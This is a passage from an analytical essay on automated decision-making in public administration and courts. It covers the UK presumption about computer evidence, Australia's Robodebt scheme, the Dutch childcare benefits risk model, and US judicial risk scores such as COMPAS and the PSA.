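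Ministers of both main parties have resisted a broader change because it would slow trials. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, quoted two of them in the February 2026 debate. Viscount Camrose had said in April 2024 that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, and Baroness Jones of Whitchurch had warned in December 2024 of unnecessary delays. Kidron replied that if computer evidence is so pervasive, it can hardly remain above the law. But delays would still be a problem. If every defendant could make the prosecution prove that each phone, camera and till had worked, guilty people would use that right to delay their trials, and victims would wait longer.

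Campaigners have since moved towards a narrower rule. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, proposed restoring section 69, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). She withdrew the amendment after the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, said the government was listening but had limited time for legislation. In March Chakrabarti proposed instead to abolish the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This largely answers the objection about delay, because most defendants have no reason to dispute a timestamp. Much would depend on what counts as a reasonable challenge, since a defendant who had to identify a specific bug first would be no better off than Misra.

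Citing a letter from Levitt in the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner, said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and that India has a strict statutory process for authentication. According to Parallel Parliament, he added that these countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt. The comparison shows that stricter rules are possible, but he gave no figures on delays, and courts in these countries work differently in other ways, so it is unclear how much such rules would slow courts in England.

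Arbuthnot also said that, after meeting Levitt, he believed she wanted to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts manage cases, instead of through legislation. Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment too, and by May the bill had become the Victims and Courts Act 2026. The ministry had promised a summary of the responses to its call for evidence but appears not to have published one by late 2026, and the presumption still stands. The inquiry's remaining findings are also outstanding, and in July 2026 Williams said his final report was still some months away.

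New rules could deal with disclosure directly. Kidron asked in March how a defendant could contest a computer's output without proper access to the system that produced it, according to Parallel Parliament. Several critics of the presumption have proposed requiring the prosecution to routinely hand over the system's error log and its record of software changes. A court would order a fuller investigation only if those documents raised a doubt. This would take little work for a well-kept system, and the defendant would not have to guess what was wrong.

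Neither section 69 nor the presumption suits programs that work with probabilities. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* calls both outdated for this reason, citing biometric tools that identify suspects and generative AI that drafts witness statements. Both rules concern whether the computer was operating properly. A program that matches faces can work as designed and still name the wrong person in a small share of cases, so a court also needs to know how often it is wrong in cases like the one being tried.

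The government is separately changing how investigators find the material they must disclose. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* describes plans for police to use AI to sort and summarise files that officers now review by hand. An average fraud case contains more than four million documents, so some automation is hard to avoid. But if the software fails to flag an error report, the defence may never learn that the report exists, even when the prosecutor acts in good faith.

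## Benefit debts in Australia and fraud risk scores in the Netherlands

In the 2010s two governments left it to people on benefits to prove that they owed nothing, much as the Post Office had done to subpostmasters. Australia demanded repayment of debts that a computer had calculated by simple division, while the Dutch tax service used a machine-learning model to choose which parents to investigate over their childcare benefits. In both countries people inside the government warned that something was wrong, but their superiors carried on. Commentators often cite both scandals as examples of officials trusting computers too much, but it is hard to explain by trust alone why the schemes continued after those warnings.

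### How income averaging creates a debt

Robodebt is the nickname of an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, the Department of Human Services devised the scheme and the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015.

An Australian's benefits depend on what she earns each fortnight, which she reports to the department. The tax office has figures from employers that cover a longer period, often a whole year. The department had compared the two sets of figures for years before Robodebt. When they didn't match, an officer would usually look further, for example by asking the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt the department wrote to the claimant instead. If she didn't supply her fortnightly earnings, its computer took the employer's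 total for the period and recalculated her benefits as if she had earned the same amount every fortnight, a method called income averaging.

In an invented example, a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight in a shop for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefits. Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and claimants lose 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above A$100. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 a fortnight over the 26 fortnights.

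| During the 13 fortnights on benefits | What happened | What averaging shows |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$500 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | A$600 | A$400 |
| Benefit she received per fortnight | A$600 | A$600 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$200 |
| Total debt | A$0 | A$2,600 |

The whole A$2,600 is false, and the woman now looks as if she hid her earnings.

Averaging can also understate a real debt. Suppose she had claimed the full benefit all year and hidden the shop job. She would owe A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights she worked, or A$5,850. Averaging would put the debt at A$200 for each of 26 fortnights, or A$5,200, which is A$650 too low.

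Averaging is only reliable for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, analysed government data for the Royal Commission and found that almost nobody on benefits who had any income had completely stable earnings while Robodebt was running, according to ANU Reporter. Whiteford writes in Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A student on benefits who finishes her course in November and starts a full-time job will have both benefits and wages in the same tax year, like the woman in the example.

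### Leaving people to disprove the debt

A claimant could prevent averaging by entering her pay for each fortnight on a government website. By 2016 some of those fortnights were five or six years earlier. She might have thrown away her payslips, and her employer might have gone out of business. The department averaged her income if she didn't reply to its letter, which she sometimes never saw because it had gone to an old address. Officials had legal powers to demand records from employers and banks, but under Robodebt they largely stopped using those powers. The department could also take the supposed debt out of her tax refund or pass it to a private debt collector.

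Some people couldn't have given accurate figures even at the time. barnoldlaw (2022), a legal blog, reproduces evidence that a youth worker gave to an Australian Senate committee. The worker did irregular shifts at three rates of pay and never knew how much the next payment would be. Staff at the benefits agency told the worker to guess. The agency later demanded a large sum, and the worker's payslips made no difference.

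Before automation, officers carried out roughly 20,000 of these reviews a year. By late 2016 the department was sending out about that many letters a week. To have an officer check each case properly, it would have needed many more staff, and paying them would have used up much of the money it hoped to recover.

By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Australian financial regulator APRA's summary of the inquiry. Ministers defended it, partly by pointing to the small number of complaints. But complaints are a poor measure of errors here, because someone who can't find her payslips and assumes the government has done its sums correctly may pay without complaining. Trust in the calculation probably led some people to pay, though nobody has established how many.

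### What Australian officials knew

The Royal Commission's findings, published in July 2023, make it hard to argue that the people in charge simply believed the computer. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that debts calculated by averaging might be unlawful. In February 2015, officials told their minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to the Cabinet soon afterwards stated that no legislation was needed and didn't mention averaging.

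The Commission found that Morrison had allowed the Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the advice had changed. Morrison, who was prime minister from 2018 to 2022, rejects the finding and says he relied on his officials. The Commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading but stayed silent. In its view, she knew that Morrison wanted the scheme and that the government couldn't make the promised savings without averaging. Campbell had described the omission as an oversight.

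More warnings followed. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who knew the older manual checks, told her superiors that the scheme was producing false debts. The same year Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal for benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes many such rulings. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The department could have appealed to get a public ruling, but it accepted its losses and kept averaging other people's income. In 2018 a law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

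Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the inquiry, had expected to learn how a "patently unreliable" method became part of a government scheme. In her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public. She also found it remarkable how little interest anyone had taken in whether it was legal.

These findings concern a fairly small group of senior officials and ministers. Many other employees had no reason to know about the legal advice. Some may have assumed that a national debt system must have a sound legal basis, in which case they would have been trusting their department more than its computer.

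### The cost and the settlements

Sources differ on how many people Robodebt affected because they count different things. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Mortgage Business counts everyone who received an unlawful debt, whether or not they paid it, and reports A$1.73 billion in debts and more than 400,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. Mothers of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Commission.

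The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken, went to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis and announced it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. The following year it settled a class action for A$1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million, less than A$300 a person, was compensation.

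According to SBS, Holmes advised against a separate compensation scheme because she thought it would be too complex, and suggested raising benefit payments instead. But the claimants used evidence the inquiry had uncovered to reopen their case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million, a little over A$1,000 a person.

Holding individuals responsible has been slower. The Standard reported that Holmes referred some people for possible civil or criminal action and named them only in a sealed chapter. She also recommended a body to monitor automated decisions. In 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission decided not to investigate the six people she had referred to it. The commission's inspector then criticised the chief commissioner for staying involved in the decision despite a conflict of interest. In February 2025 the commission announced that it would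 investigate them.

### How the Dutch model scored parents

The Dutch government reimburses part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. The tax service pays in advance and checks most of the details later, which leaves the system open to fraud. A criminal group exploited this by bringing people from Bulgaria, registering them at Dutch addresses and collecting benefits in their names. The affair strengthened a crackdown on benefit fraud that had begun in 2011.

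In 2013 the tax service adopted its "risk classification model", which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes. The developers compared past applications that the tax service had classed as correct or incorrect and identified several dozen risk factors. Each factor that applied to a new application added points according to its weight, and the total was the risk score. The more an application resembled earlier incorrect ones, the higher it scored. The model could also adjust itself as it processed new cases, without a programmer writing the changes. The tax service approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to a civil servant.

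The score measured the risk that an application was incorrect, not the risk that it was fraudulent. A parent who reads Dutch poorly may be more likely to fill in a form wrongly without being any more dishonest. The model could therefore have been good at predicting mistakes but useless for finding fraud. The tax service described its purpose as supervision and said it was looking for inaccuracies. Amnesty International argues that this was fraud detection in practice, and the civil servants who reviewed the files could indeed label a parent a fraudster even for a small mistake.

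One of the model's factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government replied to Amnesty International that this didn't make nationality a risk factor, because the model didn't distinguish between foreign nationalities. This defence is weak because a French and a Ghanaian applicant could both receive a higher score for not being Dutch. The way the tax service collected its examples may have made this worse. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that if police stop people from one group more often, their records will overstate that group's share of crime, and a model trained on those records will repeat the error. Similarly, if benefits staff checked foreign parents more closely, they would have found more of those parents' mistakes.

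*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), is the most detailed official account of how nationality was used. It describes three unlawful practices. The benefits office kept information about Dutch citizens' second nationalities, used nationality in the model, and used it to look for organised fraud. The authority also considered the last two discriminatory. It later fined the tax service €2.75 million, according to Computable.

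The benefits office seems to have been an unreliable source of information about its own system. In July 2017 the tax service told the authority that it didn't use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that this had been incorrect or incomplete. Whoever drafted the 2017 statement may have lied, or may not have known what was in the model.

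### What the caseworker knew

The civil servant who received a high-scoring file could see the application but not why it had scored highly. If she had known that citizenship had pushed a file over the threshold, she could have checked the parent's right to live in the country and moved on. Without knowing the reason, she could only look through the whole file for something wrong.

Under strict rules, that kind of search will often succeed. If 30% of all files contained a small defect, such as a missing signature, a caseworker who examined 100 files chosen at random would find about 30 "incorrect" applications. If those files had come with high risk scores, she might easily conclude that the scores were good, even though they contained no information.

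The tax service also suspended payments as soon as the model selected an application, before anyone had read the file, so a parent could lose her child's nursery place while waiting for a caseworker. When parents asked what was wrong or which document was missing, the tax service often refused to tell them, and the caseworker couldn't have explained the score.

These facts show that human review was poor, but not that caseworkers deferred to the model. A caseworker who thought the scores were worthless would still have had the same file, the same lack of information and the same rules.

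### How the recovery rules multiplied the harm

For years, the Dutch tax service reclaimed a whole year's benefit if a parent had not paid all of her own share of the childcare costs. Suppose a nursery costs €12,000 a year and the government covers 90%. The parent receives €10,800 and owes the nursery the other €1,200, but pays only €700 of it. She has then spent €11,500 on childcare, and 90% of that is €10,350, so a proportionate rule would require her to return €450. The all-or-nothing rule required her to return the full €10,800, 24 times as much.

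Poorer families faced larger repayment demands because they had received more. According to Amnesty International, the government covered up to 96% of childcare costs for parents with low incomes and 33.3% for those with high incomes. A poor family with a childcare bill of €12,000 could therefore have to repay €11,520, and a rich one about €4,000, for the same mistake.

Another rule determined whether parents could pay in instalments. If the tax service had labelled a parent a fraudster, it automatically added a finding of deliberate intent or gross negligence when she had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. Nobody checked what she had intended, and the finding barred her from paying in instalments. The tax service used the €3,000 threshold only to get through thousands of requests faster. The rule needed no learned model and was simple enough for a clerk to apply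 by hand, but it may have ruined more families than the risk score did.

The courts allowed the all-or-nothing rule for years. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, abandoned it in October 2019, ruling that the law allowed proportionate repayment. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee concluded that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also blamed parliament for passing harsh legislation and the administrative courts for upholding it. The government resigned the next month.

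The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. By mid-2021 about 42,000 people had come forward and 19,000 had received the money. By 2025 nearly 70,000 had applied, the state had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims, and many were still waiting for a decision on their further losses. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud checks because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

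### Selection by people and by the model

Officials identified some of the families in the scandal without using the model. From 2013 a team known as CAF, drawn from several parts of the tax service, looked for organised fraud, often by investigating all the customers of a childcare agency. Staff also searched by nationality. After an alert concerning 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

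Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, reports odds ratios that allow a rough comparison between the model and CAF. These ratios compare the odds of selection for people of foreign descent with the odds for everyone else, so a ratio of 1 would mean that descent made no difference. In 2014 the ratio was 8.39 for the model and 16.10 for CAF. If each had selected 1 in 100 people of Dutch descent, the model would have selected about 8 in 100 people of foreign descent and CAF about 14.

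So in that year selection was more lopsided where people chose the targets than where the model did. The comparison is limited because the ratios don't separate the effect of descent from that of income, family size or choice of nursery, and because CAF was looking for organised fraud while the model was used to find any incorrect application. But the ratios count against the idea that officials would have treated parents fairly without a computer.

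### Do civil servants follow an algorithm over other evidence?

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, to test whether officials defer to algorithms. Participants made decisions about teachers at a fictional school. They saw a prediction of how well the teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others read that a human expert had.

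In three experiments, with 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 Dutch civil servants respectively, participants followed the algorithm's prediction no more often than the expert's. Both sources may still have influenced them. Participants also worked on paper, with no backlog or savings target and with the contradictory evidence in front of them, whereas a Dutch caseworker often had to ask a family for it.

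The second and third experiments also varied the teacher's ethnic background to look for what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, which is following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a minority that people often stereotype negatively. The effect was about the same whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

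The civil servants in the third experiment showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made them more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Civil servants may always have behaved differently from the general public, or the finding in the second experiment may have been a fluke. Selective adherence has therefore appeared in only the smaller of the two experiments that tested for it. Repeating the experiment with civil servants in a country that had no such scandal would help decide between these explanations.

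The finding that people did not defer more to algorithms is firmer, since it appeared three times. The Greek teachers did defer more to an AI's harsh grade than to a colleague's, but that effect was modest, so the two sets of results do not differ much.

### Trust, savings and law

Robodebt's income averaging was basic arithmetic, and its flaw was easy to understand, while Dutch caseworkers couldn't see how their model had reached a score. The Australian case suggests that opaque technology isn't the main cause of such scandals, because many people found the error early, including a compliance officer, a tribunal member and thousands of claimants, but lacked the power to stop the scheme.

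The role of human staff also differed. Under Robodebt, the department often raised a debt without any officer examining the claimant's earnings, whereas in the Netherlands a person reviewed the high-scoring files. Merely requiring a human reviewer would have helped in Australia, because an officer who asked for payslips could have caught the false debts. Human review did little in the Netherlands because the reviewer didn't know the reason for the score and the rules punished trivial mistakes.

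Money explains what happened in both countries better than trust does. The Australian government expected Robodebt to save more than a billion dollars, and Campbell's silence, as the Commission describes it, makes sense only given those expected savings. The Dutch tax service had to show that its new fraud detection methods paid for themselves through the money recovered from alleged fraudsters, and a proportionate demand for €450 would have contributed little to that target. Amnesty International calls this requirement a perverse incentive to seize money whether or not the accusation was correct.

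Robodebt was unlawful from the start, and officials kept that from coming out by keeping legal advice quiet and not appealing when they lost in the tribunal. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the highest administrative court backed the all-or-nothing rule for years. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch benefits office, wrote in a memo that the office had wrongly treated parents in one CAF investigation and should compensate them, but her superiors didn't follow her advice.

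The aura of objectivity therefore played a smaller part, though it may have made both schemes easier to defend in public. A minister sounds more credible announcing that data matching has found thousands of overpayments than explaining that his department divided everyone's income by 26. Some claimants probably paid because the calculation seemed objective. But the government could also take their tax refunds, and many would have paid even if a clerk had worked out the debt by hand.

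## Risk scores given to judges in the United States

American judges are much freer to ignore a risk score than the Dutch caseworkers were. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until trial and whether he must first post bail, money he can lose if he doesn't return to court. After a conviction, a judge chooses the sentence. In many courts, the judge now sees a score at one of these stages, estimating how likely the defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again. Supporters hoped the scores would keep low-risk people out of jail, while critics feared that judges would treat the scores as scientific fact. Studies of judges' decisions don't support either expectation very well.

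### How answers become a score

To build a risk tool, developers search the records of past defendants for facts that correlated with a missed hearing or a new arrest. They keep a few of these facts, assign points to each and divide the totals into bands. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for decisions before trial, is simple enough that Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) explains it in four pages. It uses nine factors covering the defendant's age, current charge and record to produce a score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear in court, another for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no "violence flag" for a new violent arrest.

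Suppose the police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor offence), and he missed a court date last year.

| His answers | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 | not used |
| Current charge not violent | not used | not used | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
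| One misdemeanour conviction, none for a felony or violence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years, none earlier | 2 | 1 | not used |
| No earlier sentence to jail or prison | not used | 0 | not used |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no flag |

If he had been 23, he would have had five points instead of seven for risk of a new arrest, and a score of 4. The pending charge adds three points, although no court has found him guilty of it.

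People made the important choices, starting with what to predict, long before anyone entered a defendant's answers. The tool predicts arrests rather than crimes, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. An arrest by summons counts as a new arrest just as much as one that leads to jail. A missed hearing counts if the court issues a warrant or something similar, whether the defendant fled the state or missed a bus.

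The developers also chose the weights. According to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024), they worked from a data set of 750,000 observations. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each fact changes the odds of an outcome. Stanford Law School (2019) quotes a researcher who explained that they then rounded the results, partly to make scoring easier. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) now forbids courts to calculate the scores by hand, which largely removes that reason for rounding.

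Someone also had to decide where each risk band ends. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What Is Risk Assessment* says there is little empirical guidance on this and advises taking local resources into account. A county with 50 places in a supervision programme gains little from a tool that labels 500 people high-risk. The advice is sensible, but it means that whether a defendant is labelled "high risk" can depend partly on the county's resources.

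Finally, local officials decide what each score should lead to. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains that the PSA's publisher requires them to write a "release conditions matrix", which matches scores to conditions of release. The same man could go home with a reminder of his court date in one county and have to report to an officer every week in another.

### State v. Loomis

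The PSA's points are public, so the shoplifter's lawyer can find the two points for the client's age and argue about them. Eric Loomis's lawyer had no such list of points for COMPAS, a commercial risk tool made by Northpointe. Wisconsin prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with Loomis's COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales.

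The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis's two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentence, arguing that using COMPAS had violated his right to due process. Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't check whether the score was accurate. The score described a group of people rather than him, and it took his sex into account.

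In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence without dissent. On the secrecy of the scoring method, the court pointed out that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as his 12 earlier arrests. But this only lets a defendant catch wrong facts. Loomis couldn't learn how much the arrests raised his score, so he couldn't argue that they counted for too much.

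The court accepted that men reoffend more often than women and that a tool that ignored sex would score both inaccurately. It accepted the use of group data as long as the score was only one factor among several. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The judge may consider the score when assessing whether an offender could be safely supervised in the community, though that is hard to separate from deciding whether to imprison him.

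The court also required every report containing COMPAS scores to list these limits and give the judge five warnings:

- Northpointe has kept secret how it weights the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
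- Nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and users must keep checking and adjusting any such tool as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff to use in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warning about minorities refers to a dispute that had begun weeks earlier. The news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of the white ones. Northpointe replied that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both claims can be true, because if one group has a higher rate of recorded reoffending, a tool that is equally reliable for both groups will usually give high scores to a larger share of that group, including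 those who never reoffend. A judge who reads only that studies have raised questions does not learn what each side found or how both can be right.

### Whether a written warning helps

Loomis's case gives some reason to doubt that written warnings limit how courts use risk scores. His report already stated that the scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in the sentence, and the judge cited them when he ruled out probation.

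The judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given it little or no weight. The judge may have been right, since Loomis had a long record and the judge believed the prosecution's account of the shooting. But people's later explanations of their decisions are weak evidence, as Mosier's simulator study showed when pilots sincerely remembered signs of fire that they had never been shown.

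Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the court's remedy in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). They gave 878 Americans with jury experience 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. The Wisconsin warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. Putting the warnings in plainer language didn't help. When the researchers combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, participants followed the advice less, but mostly in cases where the advice was closer to the truth.

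These were lay people, and a judge who sees the same warnings every week might react differently, probably by no longer reading them. The result resembles Skitka's finding that the word "Verify" on a cockpit display had no effect. A reader warned that a tool has flaws still can't tell which scores to doubt. Putting a reoffending rate next to the score might help more. In an example from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a score of 6 may mean that 60% of people with that score reoffended in the study that tested the tool, so the judge can see that 40% did not.

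Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the court's decision but wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. She thought the court did not understand COMPAS well enough. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked but got few answers, yet the court had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief. Her proposal would require judges to do more than read a warning, though busy judges could soon meet the requirement by pasting in a standard paragraph.

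### Kentucky's judges return to their habits

The Wisconsin court was guarding against judges who give scores too much weight, but Kentucky's legislature had trouble getting judges to give them enough. A law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate risk. A judge could override the recommendation just by giving a court officer a reason over the phone, even one as short as "flight risk".

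Kentucky's tool gave each defendant a score from 0 to 24 and labelled scores below 14 low or moderate risk. Those labels covered 90% of cases, but judges had previously released only 32% of all defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. The state chose 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail, not because the statistics required it.

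In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson compared outcomes before and after the law, using records of more than a million criminal cases. The share of defendants released without posting money rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, according to The Intercept (2020), but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. Stevenson told the site that judges were "going back to their prior ways". The total number released before trial had risen only slightly, even at the start.

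A comparison over time can't separate the effect of the score from the effects of everything else that changed with the law. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013 to isolate the effect of one change, a recommendation that the law added for low- and moderate-risk cases. The scoring system stayed the same throughout, and judges could see whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk both before and after the law. High-risk cases got no recommendation, so they show what would probably have happened in the other cases without one.

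The recommendation raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail by 15 percentage points, from 31%. Albright also compared cases just below and just above the cut-off, and found an effect of 7.6 points there. Some judges may not have looked at the risk level until the law made them, which would inflate the estimate. Adjusting for this reduced it to 6.2 points.

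The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant, so trust in the tool's accuracy doesn't easily explain why it changed their decisions. Albright suggests that it gave them a defense if someone they released committed a violent crime, because they could point out that they had followed the legislature's advice. This fits Porter's account of officials who use rules to protect themselves from criticism. But judges may also have followed the recommendation because lawmakers had asked them to, or because they had to give a reason for overriding it, and these explanations are hard to distinguish using the data.

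Judges still demanded money or ordered detention in about half of the cases where the state recommended against it. Among defendants with identical scores, Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants did. Albright attributes this mainly to differences between judges, because those who served areas with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. This differs from the selective adherence by individual judges that the Dutch experiments looked for. Stevenson had also found that the law had no effect on racial gaps in detention once she allowed for different regional trends.

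### Virginia and Dane County

Virginia has used risk scores since the early 2000s in sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies such as theft, fraud and drug offences. The state recommends alternatives to prison or jail for those with the lowest scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compare the Kentucky and Virginia reforms and stress that the effects of such tools depend on how judges use them.

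In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a fuller study of Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to high-scoring defendants and shorter sentences to low-scoring ones. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Virginia's judges departed from the tool most systematically for young defendants. The tool rates them as risky, and statistically they are, but judges were lenient with them. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who does this can accept the tool's prediction and still think it shouldn't decide the sentence.

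*Judging Risk*, by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, also found that judges varied greatly in how they used risk assessments, and its survey found their attitudes quite divided. A widely shared belief in computers would not easily explain such different behaviour.

Unlike these researchers, Kosuke Imai and colleagues were able to run a randomised trial, the first of the PSA, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Staff calculated the PSA in every case, but the judge saw it in only a randomly chosen share of cases. The first analysis, published in 2023, covered 1,891 cases. Seeing the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There were weak signs that seeing it made the judge milder towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

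The lack of an overall effect doesn't prove that the judge dismissed the tool. The PSA summarises a defendant's age, charge and criminal record, and a judge who already has those facts may reach much the same view without it.

Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues analyzed the trial further in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). They counted a decision as correct if the judge required cash bail from someone who would otherwise have missed court or been arrested again, or didn't require it from someone who would have appeared in court and not been arrested again. The PSA's recommendations didn't make the judge more accurate, and following them automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge made.

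### Whether the overrides were right

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could override a risk tool. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers compared judges who received similar cases but released different shares of them. When judges overrode the tool, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the tool.

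The better judges seem to have used relevant information that the tool lacked, while the others overreacted to dramatic events. Albright cites the same researchers' finding that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. Departing from a formula made most of these judges less accurate, as it did the experts in the review by Dawes, Faust and Meehl.

The Dane County results need not conflict with those of Angelova and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so only the choice of whom to release mattered. The Dane County comparison also included the local rule for turning scores into recommendations. A tool can rank defendants by risk better than a judge does and still recommend cash bail for too many of them. If that happened in Dane County,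 a court could keep the scores and change the cut-offs.

All these measures of accuracy count only missed hearings and arrests. They treat a lenient sentence for a 19-year-old who later steals again as a mistake, even if the judge foresaw the risk and thought prison would be unjust. Some overrides that look like poor predictions are probably disagreements about punishment. That defense is weaker for bail, where judges have the narrower legal task of getting defendants back to court and protecting the public in the meantime.

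### What a score draws attention to

A score can also affect a judge's decision even when the judge doesn't follow it. In an experiment with 2,140 lay people, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) found that showing participants a risk assessment made their pretrial decisions depend more on how risky they thought the defendant was. Counting how often judges override scores would miss this effect, because a person might disagree with the score and still give less thought to the job a defendant would lose if jailed.

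Judges can also interpret the same risk score differently depending on the defendant's wealth. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave 340 judges a written case about a relatively poor or relatively well-off defendant, with or without risk information. The risk information made judges less likely to imprison the richer defendant but more likely to imprison the poorer one. It may have led them to see poverty as a source of risk rather than a reason for leniency.

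*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, found that they invoked risk scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. The judges faced heavy caseloads, a duty to protect the public and possible criticism. A judge who cites a score only when it supports detention is hardly deferring to it, but she may be relying on other people's belief that it is objective. A defence lawyer who hears her cite the score can't easily tell whether it persuaded her or only supported a decision she had already made.

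## Wrongful arrests after face recognition matches

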